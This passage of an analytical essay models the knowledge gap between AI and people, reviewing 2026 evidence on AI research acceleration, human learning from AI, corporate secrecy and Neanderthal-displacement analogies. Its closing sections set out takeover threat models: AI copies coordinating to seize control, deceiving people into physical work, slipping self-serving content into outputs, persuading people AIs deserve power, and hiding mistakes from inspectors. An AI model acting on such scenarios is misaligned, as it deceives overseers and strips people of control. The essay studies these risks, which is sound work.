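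$$\frac{dT}{dt} = gT \qquad\qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = u(T - A)$$

The ratio R = T/A measures how far ahead AI is. It grows at the difference between the growth rates of T and A:

$$\frac{1}{R}\frac{dR}{dt} = g - u(R - 1)$$

When R is close to 1, people have little to learn from AI, so AI pulls away. As R rises, people have more to learn and their stock grows faster, until it also grows at the rate g. The right-hand side is then zero, and the proportional gap settles at

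$$\frac{T - A}{A} = R - 1 = \frac{g}{u}$$

The gap also has a length in time. If people know today as much as AI knew τ years ago, AI's stock has since grown by a factor of $e^{g\tau}$, which must equal R. The time lag is therefore

$$\tau = \frac{\ln(1 + g/u)}{g}$$

Three invented cases show how the two measures can differ. Both rates apply continuously. AI's stock doubles about every 17 months if g is 0.5 and about every four months if g is 2. People close roughly a sixth of the remaining difference each month if u is 2, and roughly a tenth each year if u is 0.1.

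| Case | g | u | Gap in stock | Lag in time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Moderate discovery, quick learners | 0.5 | 2 | 25% | about 5 months |
| Moderate discovery, slow learners | 0.5 | 0.1 | 500% | about 3.6 years |
| Rapid discovery, quick learners | 2 | 2 | 100% | about 4 months |

If AI's discoveries speed up fourfold and people learn as quickly as before, the gap in stock rises from 25 to 100 percent, but the lag falls from about five months to four. AI discovers far more in those four months than it used to in five, so a headline that people were only four months behind could be accurate but misleading. In this model the lag can never exceed 1/u years, however fast AI makes discoveries, so quick learners stay less than six months behind and slow learners less than ten years.

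If u is zero, people's stock of knowledge stays constant and R grows without limit. With g = 0.5, an AI that started level with people would have about 148 times as much knowledge as them after ten years.

The model leaves out people's own discoveries. If those discoveries increase people's stock of knowledge at a rate h, the gap settles at (g − h)/u, so with h = 0.1 the slow learners' gap is 400 percent instead of 500. If h is at least as large as g, people do not fall behind. The model also leaves out what AI learns from people, and it treats people as one learner, though most new findings reach only a few specialists.

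Its most doubtful assumption is that people learn in proportion to how much they have left to learn. The slow learners close only a tenth of the gap each year, but because the gap is so large, their stock grows as fast as AI's. A real student does not learn five times as fast in a library five times as big. In 2005 the economists Jess Benhabib and Mark Spiegel compared the model with one in which followers can never grow faster than u, and found that the second fitted the records of different countries better. Its equation is

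$$\frac{dA}{dt} = uA\left(1 - \frac{A}{T}\right)$$

In this version, the gap still levels off at 33 percent when people learn quickly and the rate of discovery is moderate. In the other two cases it never stops growing, because g is at least as large as u. Whether people stay a few months behind a fast AI or keep falling further behind can therefore depend on whether they can learn faster when there is more to learn.

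### How fast AI is improving

Nobody can count everything that AI knows, so evidence about g has to come from how quickly models improve. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research and development (R&D). It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

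METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems 1.9 times as quickly as a year earlier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result also depends on the method. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. AP (2026) reported that the pace had roughly doubled, which is a fair summary but omits the uncertainty.

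METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

Research has to speed up much more than twofold to double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026) estimated how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because developers use more computing power and researchers find methods that use it better. Suppose better methods contribute two units of progress a year and more computing power contributes one. To double the total from three units to six while computing power still contributes one, methods have to contribute five, or 2.5 times as much as before. Cotra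 works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Researchers also need computing power to test their methods. If experiments and researchers' work matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of the improvement in methods. Cotra puts this required speed-up at roughly four to nine times. The easiest improvements also run out sooner when research goes faster. Allowing for this, Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, with a wide margin of error, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. If this is roughly right, even an enormous speed-up in researchers' work raises g by much less.

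METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On tasks with checkable answers, it rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours for the public models of November 2026. If task length were the same as knowledge, g would be about 2.3, slightly above the rapid case in the table.

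But tasks do not always get harder for AI in proportion to their length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The trend in time horizons seems more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a plausible error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short.

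Companies' records of their own work suggest that the horizons extrapolated from METR's tests overstate how long a task AI can complete in everyday use. Naam (2026) compared these horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap widened between June and October.

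Models lag on judgment, which no program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage of two tests of judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving here too. METR rated the best of them "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. For now, people probably have an advantage in choosing what to investigate, which adds to h in the model.

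The steepest acceleration is in how well models predict text. OpenAI published scores for 13 of its models on a fixed sample from its own codebase, with lower scores meaning better predictions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Predicting a company's code well is very different from discovering something new, so this does not mean that g has risen sevenfold.

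Progress on easily checked work at one leading company has probably sped up by between 1.4 and 3 times. In the model, doubling g from 0.5 to 1 with quick learners would widen the gap from 25 to 50 percent and leave the lag at about five months. But the gap settles only if g stops rising. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that in 2027 AI systems will become good enough that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. If that happens, the level at which the gap would settle could keep rising faster than people approach it.

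### When people learn from machines

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested whether people can retain a strategy found by a machine. Their 1,155 participants made ten moves through a network whose links were worth from −50 to +400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses, because only routes with those losses led to the most valuable links. People tend to avoid losses, and only one of the 600 participants in groups without machines discovered the strategy, which four others then learned. A learning program practised on 1,000 networks and discovered the strategy within five minutes, whereas the human players had time for six networks.

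Another 15 groups started with five people and three of these machines. Each later generation had eight people, who each chose a player from the previous generation to watch. They could see how well each player had scored but not which players were machines. In the first of these generations, 90 percent of people chose a machine. In nine of the 15 groups, some people still used the strategy in the last generation, three generations after anyone had last watched a machine play.

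The strategy died out in the other six groups. People who could watch the machines scored on average about 405 points more than people in the all-human groups. By the last generation, three handovers later, this advantage had fallen by 43 percent, to about 229 points. The Nelson-Phelps model does not include such forgetting. If we add it by assuming that people lose a share δ of their stock each year, the gap settles at (g + δ)/u.

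Brinkmann and colleagues expect people to adopt a machine's discovery permanently if they are unlikely to make it themselves, can learn it and pass it on, and can see that it works better. The experiment met all three conditions. The strategy can be explained in one sentence, and every player's score was visible. Outside the laboratory, people may need years to learn a useful finding and even longer to see that it works better.

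The improvement in professional Go after AlphaGo is the best real example of such learning, but the conditions were unusually good. Each game had a clear winner, and from late 2017 players could use Leela Zero, a free program, to evaluate any position. Brinkmann and colleagues cite a study in which chess grandmasters saw only a few examples of ideas that researchers had extracted from an AI system, and then applied those ideas. But grandmasters have spent most of their lives learning chess, so their u is far higher than almost anyone else's would be. Some of the change in Go may also have happened anyway, since another study cited by Brinkmann and colleagues found that parts of the shift in opening moves look less alien in light of the game's history.

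### Using a finding without understanding it

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes that proteins fold into. Biologists look up these shapes every day, but Brinkmann and colleagues note that biologists have not yet gained new intuitions about folding from AlphaFold, as Go players did about Go from AI. How fast people take up a finding therefore depends on whether they only use it or also learn to produce it themselves. Using a protein's predicted shape takes minutes, but a person may be unable to learn to predict it the way AlphaFold does.

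Mathematicians have complained about the same difference. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, signed "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but argued that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that AI companies harm the field by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Mathematicians have a professional interest in saying so, since their work depends on understanding being valuable, but solving a problem does differ from understanding the solution. Computers certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, before anyone understood all of it.

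The difference matters most for what people discover next. An engineer can use a theorem without knowing why it is true, but a mathematician who wants to adapt the proof to another problem has to understand how it works or ask an AI to adapt it. If people only use AI's findings, their stock of usable results can grow quickly while h, their own rate of discovery, stays the same or falls.

If people could learn only a share s of what AI finds, they would be chasing sT instead of T, and the ratio would settle at

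$$R = \frac{1 + g/u}{s}$$

When people learn quickly and the pace of discovery is moderate, the gap is 25 percent. It would be 39 percent if people could not learn a tenth of AI's findings, and 150 percent if they could not learn half. The gap would still level off, but practice would not remove the part caused by findings people cannot learn.

The strongest reason for optimism is that AI can also teach. A model that has found a proof can rewrite it for a student, answer questions and suggest exercises at any hour. Few mathematicians would do this for readers of their papers. The three researchers who published the new method for minimum spanning trees spent much of their effort simplifying and clarifying ideas that came from AI. Developers could have models do more of this work, which would raise u without slowing g, but they compete mainly to produce discoveries.

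### What companies keep to themselves

People cannot learn what they cannot see. If a company keeps its findings private for d years before releasing them, people are always learning from an older frontier. The ratio and the lag then become

$$R = e^{gd}\left(1 + \frac{g}{u}\right) \qquad\qquad \tau = d + \frac{\ln(1 + g/u)}{g}$$

Keeping discoveries secret lengthens the lag by the same amount whatever the pace of discovery, but it widens the gap in the stock of knowledge much more when AI discovers things quickly. With quick learners, a six-month delay raises the gap from 25 to 61 percent under moderate discovery and from 100 to 444 percent under rapid discovery. A delay that seemed harmless in 2023 could therefore matter a lot later, even if companies never became more secretive.

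Developers have stronger models than the ones they release. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) how this hides the pace of progress (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). The unreleased models make it untenable to claim that Anthropic made one big jump and otherwise continued at its old pace, but someone who looks only at public models could still argue this. Outsiders can therefore be wrong about g as well as about what AI has discovered.

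Anthropic let METR see a great deal of internal data but kept the right to remove private information from what METR published. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving and details of what might slow the company down. The public therefore has to trust METR on the central conclusion. Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to keep such findings secret, because they help it make more. It also has a safety reason if faster progress elsewhere would be dangerous.

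An earlier document shows how much a redaction can change. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it said it seemed plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

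On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. Publishing the methods would have helped thieves before banks could change their systems. Almost nobody knew what the weaknesses were, but people could still act on the news by switching to newer standards, which the companies say are not affected.

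The two companies made their discoveries separately, which suggests that one company cannot always keep a finding to itself for long. Outsiders also reinvented GCHQ's secret method of encryption within four years. When several developers have similar models, secrecy is more likely to delay the spread of a finding than to prevent it. But a rival that rediscovers something may also keep it private, so several AI companies can have a finding that nobody else knows about.

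Open-weight models limit some of this secrecy, because the best of them are only some months behind the strongest models that companies rent out. This puts a rough ceiling on d for abilities that developers of open models can reproduce. The ceiling doesn't apply to particular findings, because a university that downloads an open model does not get the results a company obtained with a better one.

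### Whether reliance on AI makes people worse at learning

People who rely on AI might become worse at learning from it, which would lower u, and might make fewer discoveries themselves, which would lower h. If g stays at 0.5 while u falls from 2 to 1 and h falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the gap rises from 20 to 45 percent, even though AI discovers things no faster than before.

In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) added AI to Henrich's model of how a group keeps or loses a skill. People in their simulation use AI either as a complement, taking suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, or as a substitute, letting it do most of the work. The researchers assumed that both uses reduce α, the typical shortfall of a learner, and β, the spread of learners' results. In the main comparison, complements cut α by 20 percent and β by 5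 percent, while substitutes cut both by half.

Henrich's formula shows why these numbers create a conflict between individuals and the group. For a craft with α = 7 and β = 1 and a group of 1,000 learners, the results relative to the best person of the previous generation are:

| Use of AI | Average learner | Best learner |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | −6.4 | +0.5 |
| Complement | −5.1 | +1.5 |
| Substitute | −3.2 | +0.2 |

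An average learner does best by using AI as a substitute, letting it do the work. But the next generation copies the best learner, and a group that uses substitutes produces fewer exceptional results, so its skill grows more slowly than if nobody used AI. In the simulation by Zhong and colleagues, groups that used AI as a substitute led at first, but groups that used it to complement their own work overtook them after 18 generations. When learners copied the habits of more successful people, substitutes still took over. Complements could win only when separate groups competed and mixed little with one another.

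These results depend on the assumption about how much AI narrows people's work. If substitutes cut the spread by 20 percent instead of 50 percent, the best learner in the table would gain 2.5, more than with complements. The simulation also leaves out discoveries made by AI itself, so it is a better description of AI that helps people write essays than of AI that proves theorems. It shows how narrowing could slow people down, but finding out whether this is happening requires evidence about real people.

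In one laboratory experiment, AI brought less variety but did not make people less inventive. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), groups tried to guess a hidden word. Each player made ten guesses, learned how close each was in meaning to the hidden word, and passed the best one to the next player. Groups that mixed people with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88 on average, compared with 65 for Gemini alone and 73 for a mixture of Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Human-only groups were slower but caught up with the mixed groups by the last rounds.

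When Gemini played without people, it kept searching near the last relatively good guess, even when that guess was still poor. Only 37 percent of the words in its games were different from one another, compared with 58 percent in the mixed groups and 86 percent when one person played a whole game alone. People in the mixed groups repeated words less often than people in all-human groups, but the rules required each player to make their own guesses, so no one could use AI as a substitute. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was a fast, inexpensive one from 2025, and a stronger model might get stuck less often.

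Records of real research look more like the simulation. In a 2026 *Nature* study, Qianyue Hao, James Evans and colleagues examined 41.3 million scientific papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was also associated with a 4.6 percent narrower range of topics across science and 22 percent less engagement between scientists. AI seems to draw researchers to questions with plenty of data. Ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so the comparison cannot show how much AI itself helped their careers. Most of the papers also predate today's agents.

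A classroom experiment published in 2025 gives clearer evidence about cause. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice. These students solved 48 percent more practice problems than classmates without AI, but scored 17 percent lower than those classmates on a later exam that everyone took without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did even better in practice and about as well on the exam as those who had practiced without AI. The same underlying model could therefore reduce learning or leave it intact, depending on how much of the work it did.

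Experienced professionals may lose skills as well. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four clinics in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics adopted it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. If AI was the cause, it weakened in a few months a skill that these doctors had used thousands of times.

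Fewer students are now learning the skills that people would need to follow AI's work in computing. In October 2026, Business Standard reported National Student Clearinghouse figures showing that US enrolment in computer and information science had fallen by more than 12 percent in a year among undergraduates and by 27 percent in two years among graduate students. Press reports attribute the decline to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs, but enrolment figures cannot show why students chose something else, and American graduate programmes also depend heavily on students from abroad. Avoiding the subject may be sensible for a student worried about finding a job, but it takes years to train someone to read a new algorithm critically. If the decline continues, the shortage of such people will be worst in the 2030s, when there may be far more new algorithms to read.

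## Whether a small learning gap could displace people

If people keep learning from AI, they may stay only slightly behind it, but that would not necessarily protect them. In some models of how the Neanderthals disappeared, *Homo sapiens* needed only a slight advantage, or none at all, to replace them. The models also help to show when a slight advantage is harmless.

### How a slight advantage adds up

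In 1989 the archaeologist Ezra Zubrow simulated Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* living side by side with slightly different death rates. A difference of about 2 percent, too small for anyone living at the time to notice, was enough to wipe out the Neanderthals in some 30 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

Small advantages matter because they compound. Suppose a group starts at a tenth of its rival's size and gains 2 percent on the rival in each round of competition. To reach ten times the rival's size, it has to multiply its relative size by 100, which takes

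$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 1.02} \approx 233 \text{ rounds}$$

The Neanderthals in Zubrow's simulation died out much sooner than this. A 2 percent advantage multiplies a group's relative size by only 1.8 in 30 rounds, so the simulated difference must have acted several times in each lifetime, or competition must have magnified it.

The length of a round matters as much as the size of the advantage. In *Living on the edge*, a simulation of Neanderthal populations, a generation lasts 25 years. If each round is one generation, 233 rounds take about 5,800 years. This is close to the roughly 5,000 years it took Neanderthals to disappear after *Homo sapiens* arrived, according to Stanford News' *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016). If a round lasted three months, the same change would take 58 years.

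| Advantage per round | Rounds needed | With 25-year rounds | With three-month rounds |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2% | 2,305 | about 58,000 years | about 580 years |
| 2% | 233 | about 5,800 years | about 58 years |
| 20% | 26 | 650 years | 6.5 years |

An advantage of 0.2 percent with three-month rounds therefore displaces a rival ten times sooner than an advantage of 2 percent with 25-year rounds. AI could displace people faster than *Homo sapiens* displaced Neanderthals, even with a far smaller advantage.

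The calculation assumes that the advantage never shrinks, which is doubtful if the losing group can copy the winners. Suppose the larger group's copying reduces the 2 percent advantage by a hundredth of its current value each round. The smaller group then stops gaining at about 73 percent of its rival's size and never overtakes it. *Model suggests Neanderthal extinction occurred due to human cultural superiority* (2016), a news report, noted that it was unclear why the Neanderthals would not simply have copied the newcomers' better methods. People have far better opportunities to copy AI than the Neanderthals had to copy the newcomers, at least when AI developers publish what it finds.

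### Why AI may not compete in rounds

Each round of competition among hunter-gatherers changed how many people were born and how many died. A band that found more food raised more children, who needed land. The number of AI copies depends instead on how many chips companies buy and how much work customers pay for. Developers often release a new model after a few months, but a model that is 2 percent better does not reduce the human population by 2 percent. The previous model was already doing much of the work that the new one takes over.

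Budgets are a closer match. When a hospital decides each year how much to spend on staff and how much on AI agents, the two compete in yearly rounds. If a retailer lets software divide its advertising money between human and AI designers, the rounds might be daily. The agents' share of spending could compound, but contracts, labour laws and customers' habits would slow it down. People who lost this work could also move to jobs that AI had not yet entered, though this would get harder as AI entered more jobs.

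### How much the two sides want the same things

*An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) adds culture to a standard ecological model of two species competing for resources. In the model, larger populations invent more, and better techniques let the same land support more people. Each species can therefore stabilize at either a large population with a high level of culture or a small population with a low level.

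One study found that a small group with more culture could drive out a larger group with less, even if the two were equally intelligent. This was more likely when populations grew faster than culture changed, probably because the smaller group could use its lead to grow before the larger group caught up. AI fits this condition well because a developer with spare chips can double the number of copies in an afternoon, while people take years to learn a new field.

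A later model by some of the same researchers is more useful for judging a small gap. Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, examined how the outcome depends on whether the two groups compete for the same resources. Let *H* be the population that the stronger group could support if it lived alone, and *L* the population that the weaker group could support. Let *b* be how much each member of one group reduces the resources available to the other, compared with a member of the other group itself. It is 0 if the groups need entirely different things and 1 if they need exactly the same things. When both groups survive, the weaker one settles at

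$$N_{\text{weak}} = \frac{L - bH}{1 - b^2}$$

The weaker group survives alongside an established stronger group only if *b* is less than *L*/*H*. If the stronger group could support 1,000 people by itself, the formula gives these results:

| Weaker group's population if alone | Overlap (*b*) | Weaker group ends at | Stronger group ends at |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 0.20 | 313 | 938 |
| 500 | 0.60 | 0 | 1,000 |
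| 950 | 0.60 | 547 | 672 |
| 950 | 0.96 | 0 | 1,000 |

This partly supports the view that a small gap means a small danger. A group that is 5 percent weaker than its rival disappears only if their needs overlap by more than 95 percent, while a group that is half as strong disappears once the overlap passes 50 percent.

Early farmers and foragers in Europe show that two groups can be helped to coexist by needing few of the same resources. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* used DNA to estimate that they competed for only about a fifth of their resources. The farmers had three to seven times the foragers' effective population, a genetic measure of size, yet the two groups lived near each other in central Europe for a long time. Foraging as a way of life eventually disappeared from the region.

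People and AI mostly need different things, such as food and homes for people and chips for AI. But both use electricity and land, and they increasingly compete for paid work. This overlap grows if AI learns to do more kinds of jobs, even if its lead in each job stays the same. A 5 percent lead that was harmless when AI could do a third of people's work could therefore displace people when AI can do nearly all of it. Wakano and colleagues' model leaves out this kind of change and the possibility that one group learns the other's skills.

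### Replacement without any advantage

In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) gave *Homo sapiens* no advantage. In their model, Europe has room for a fixed number of bands, all of them Neanderthal at the start. At each step, one band dies out at random, and a copy of another band, chosen at random regardless of species, takes its place. Occasionally a band arrives from Africa and may take the empty place instead.

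In Kolodny and Feldman's model, the Neanderthals always disappear. Each species' share of Europe rises and falls by chance, but if *Homo sapiens* die out there, another band can come from Africa, while the Neanderthals have no population elsewhere to replace them. When Kolodny and Feldman also let Neanderthals migrate into Africa, the result depended heavily on how many bands each species started with. A species that started with twice as many bands was nearly four times as likely to replace the other.

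Jobs can change hands in a similar way. In a hypothetical market of 1,000 bookkeeping jobs, people hold every job at first. Each year a tenth of the jobs that people hold fall vacant, and employers toss a coin to decide whether to fill each one with a person or AI. If no job ever goes back from AI to a person, people hold half of the jobs after about 14 years and a tenth after about 45, even though people and AI are equally good at bookkeeping. Real employers can switch back, as the payments company Klarna did in 2025 when it began hiring people again for customer service after relying heavily on AI. Making sure employers can still switch back may protect people more than narrowing the learning gap would.

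Luck mattered in the Paleolithic because populations were small. Kolodny and Feldman calculate that it would have outweighed an advantage of 0.01 percent or less, and perhaps one as large as 1 percent where only hundreds or thousands of people were in contact. In a modern market, people are much less likely to be saved by luck from a competitor with a small advantage. A trading program that wins 50.1 percent of its even-money bets has about a 98 percent chance of being ahead after a million bets, although its results over the first hundred would depend almost entirely on luck.

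The model shows that the Neanderthals could have disappeared without being worse at anything, but it doesn't show that this happened. Kolodny and Feldman think the two species probably differed in ways that affected survival. Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction* reports the opposite result from a computer simulation, that only competition with *Homo sapiens* could explain such a rapid disappearance.

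### A rival that was already declining

*Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (Shao, Klein and colleagues, 2025) simulated individual people moving around Spain and Portugal between 50,000 and 38,000 years ago, as the climate swung between warm and cold. The model was run 1,000 times for each of three sets of assumptions about how well Neanderthals could live off the land and how fast their population could grow. Under the two more favourable sets, cold periods alone did not wipe them out. Under the least favourable, about 100 Neanderthals could survive near the coasts, but they died out in 10 percent of the runs and fell below 50 people in 60 percent. Most of these collapses came during a severe cold period that began before *Homo sapiens* arrived.

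Shao and colleagues conclude that blaming the Neanderthals' extinction on *Homo sapiens* alone is "unwarranted". According to the University of Cologne's *Study models the transition from Neanderthals to modern humans in Europe*, the two groups never met in most of the runs. But the model does not explain why the Neanderthals' growth had slowed. The researchers inferred the slowdown from the fact that the Neanderthals died out. They also say they gave the two species similar abilities to live off the land, yet in the runs with both groups, the best land supported three *Homo sapiens* for every two Neanderthals.

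*Living on the edge* points to a similar weakness. With birth and death rates typical of hunter-gatherers and great apes, its simulated Neanderthals had a 20 percent chance of dying out within 10,000 years, and the smallest of their three regional groups had a 60 percent chance. Newcomers can replace a population that fragile without having any advantage over it. Eight billion people are in no such danger, but particular groups of experts could be. If few students train as programmers, AI could take over programming partly because too few people are left to do it.

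### Who controls the supply of AI

*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, from 2025, assumes an unlimited supply of *Homo sapiens* who repeatedly join Neanderthal communities in small numbers. According to The Debrief, interbreeding could then have replaced almost all the Neanderthals' DNA within 10,000 to 30,000 years. Nobody could have stopped people from leaving Africa, but people do control the supply of AI, because every copy needs somebody to provide chips and electricity. In Gilpin and colleagues' model, better techniques directly feed a larger population. AI's discoveries lead to more copies only if the people who profit from them keep buying chips, which they have strong reasons to do but could stop doing.

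In her essay for AI Impacts, Grace describes other obstacles between intelligence and power. AI systems cannot own property or vote, and nobody pays them. A person's power depends heavily on being employed, listened to and trusted, and people can deny AI all three. Grace also doubts that intelligence usually outweighs such advantages. People with an IQ of 130 earn only very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and elephants do not rule gnats, although they are smarter. The income gap is weak evidence about AI, because even a clever person cannot make a million copies of themselves.

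A small advantage may also bring little benefit. Grace suggests that forks are already about 95 percent as good as they can be, so even a brilliant designer could improve them only slightly. In a lawsuit or a takeover bid, however, a slight edge can decide who gets everything. A commenter on her essay argued similarly that an AI only slightly better than people at business or war could do enormous damage.

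Grace recognizes that these obstacles can fail. An AI that writes advertisements might slip in material that serves its own goals. Persuasive AI systems might convince people that AIs are an oppressed minority that deserves power. She also says AI might take power in the long run if it becomes more capable and nothing else changes.

A long-lasting obstacle can give way quickly. *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals were in contact in the Levant for tens of thousands of years before *Homo sapiens* spread across the rest of Eurasia in a few thousand. *Disease transmission and introgression can explain the long-lasting contact zone* proposes that each species carried diseases to which the other had little resistance. If this is right, the length of the standoff was poor evidence that it would last, because the disease barrier was gradually weakening.

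The barriers around AI have changed a good deal since Grace wrote in 2022. AI agents still have no legal rights to property or pay, but companies give them access to email, software and payment systems. In 2025 Google introduced a standard way for agents to make purchases for users. An agent doesn't need to own a bank account to spend from it. The account's owner can set a limit or cancel the access, but this is much harder for a company that has dismissed everyone who knew how to pay its suppliers than for a household whose agent buys groceries.

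### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), argued that AI could overpower humanity without being smarter than people. Karnofsky worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy at the time and later joined Anthropic, where Clearer Thinking says he works on its safety policy. His argument is roughly as follows:

1. Developers build AI with skills similar to people's.
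2. They can run an enormous number of copies, because training takes far more computing power than running one copy.
3. The copies share the aim of taking control from people.
4. They gain money, human helpers and chips that people cannot switch off.
5. They can then defeat humanity much as a hostile nation of the same size might, without any breakthrough in intelligence.

Karnofsky wrote that a population of AI copies "in the same ballpark" as humanity's would be enough to create a "civilization-level problem". The argument does not require a learning gap, because copies that were only as good as people could still win if they worked together while people were divided.

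Karnofsky estimated that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could afterwards run several hundred million copies for about a year. A calculation based on today's language models gives a far lower number. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token the model reads, while producing a token takes about two. The computing power needed to train on 20 trillion tokens could therefore produce about 60 trillion. A person who thought in words at 150 words a minute, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would think about 24 million tokens a year. By this measure, the computing power for that training run could match the thinking of 2.5 million people for a year.

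But developers now use far more computing power to run their models than this calculation allows for. Malde estimated that deployed models process hundreds of trillions of tokens a day. If the true figure is 200 trillion and the models write a tenth of those tokens, they produce as many words each day as about 200 million such people could think. If that output doubled every year, it would match that of the whole human population in a little over five years.

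These figures are very rough. The one-tenth share is a guess, and a model may need many more or far fewer words than a person to solve the same problem. Much of the output is also recipes, emails and repeated attempts at the same computer program. Even so, Karnofsky's assumption about numbers looks more plausible than it did in 2022, when few people used language models at work.

His assumption about skills has proved only partly right, because AI is still poor at the physical work needed to defend a power station or repair a chip factory. It could hire people to do this work or deceive them into doing it, but only while enough people were willing to help, and those people could talk to the police.

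The most important assumption is that the copies all share the goal of taking control. Copies with the output of 200 million people do not amount to a hostile nation if they are answering questions for rival companies. If one millionth of that output served the AI systems' own goals, that share would equal the thinking of only about 200 people. But copies of one model share its faults, so a harmful goal that developers missed in training could appear in millions of copies at once.

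### What has to be true before a gap matters

A lead in learning threatens people only if whoever has the lead has goals that conflict with theirs. An AI collective that discovers better medicines and gives them to patients has learned more than they have without displacing them. The conflicting goals could also belong to a company or government that uses AI against everyone else, and competition between companies could gradually reduce people's influence even if nobody intended it.

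The AI systems also have to act in the same direction. Groups of agents often coordinate badly today, but copies with the same fault might not need to coordinate. If thousands of copies each hid their mistakes from inspectors, the effect would be much like a conspiracy, even if none of them had communicated.

Finally, somebody has to give AI control of resources or fail to stop it from taking them. This is the easiest condition to observe, since a government can count chips and power stations but cannot reliably read a model's goals from its weights. If agents can run a power station 2 percent more cheaply than engineers can, its owner has a reason to put them in charge, and competing owners have a reason to follow. A small learning gap could therefore lead people to hand over control, even though it would not by itself let AI seize a station. Once the last engineers who could run the stations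 without AI have retired, the owners will still have the legal right to switch the agents off but may be unable to do so without losing the electricity.
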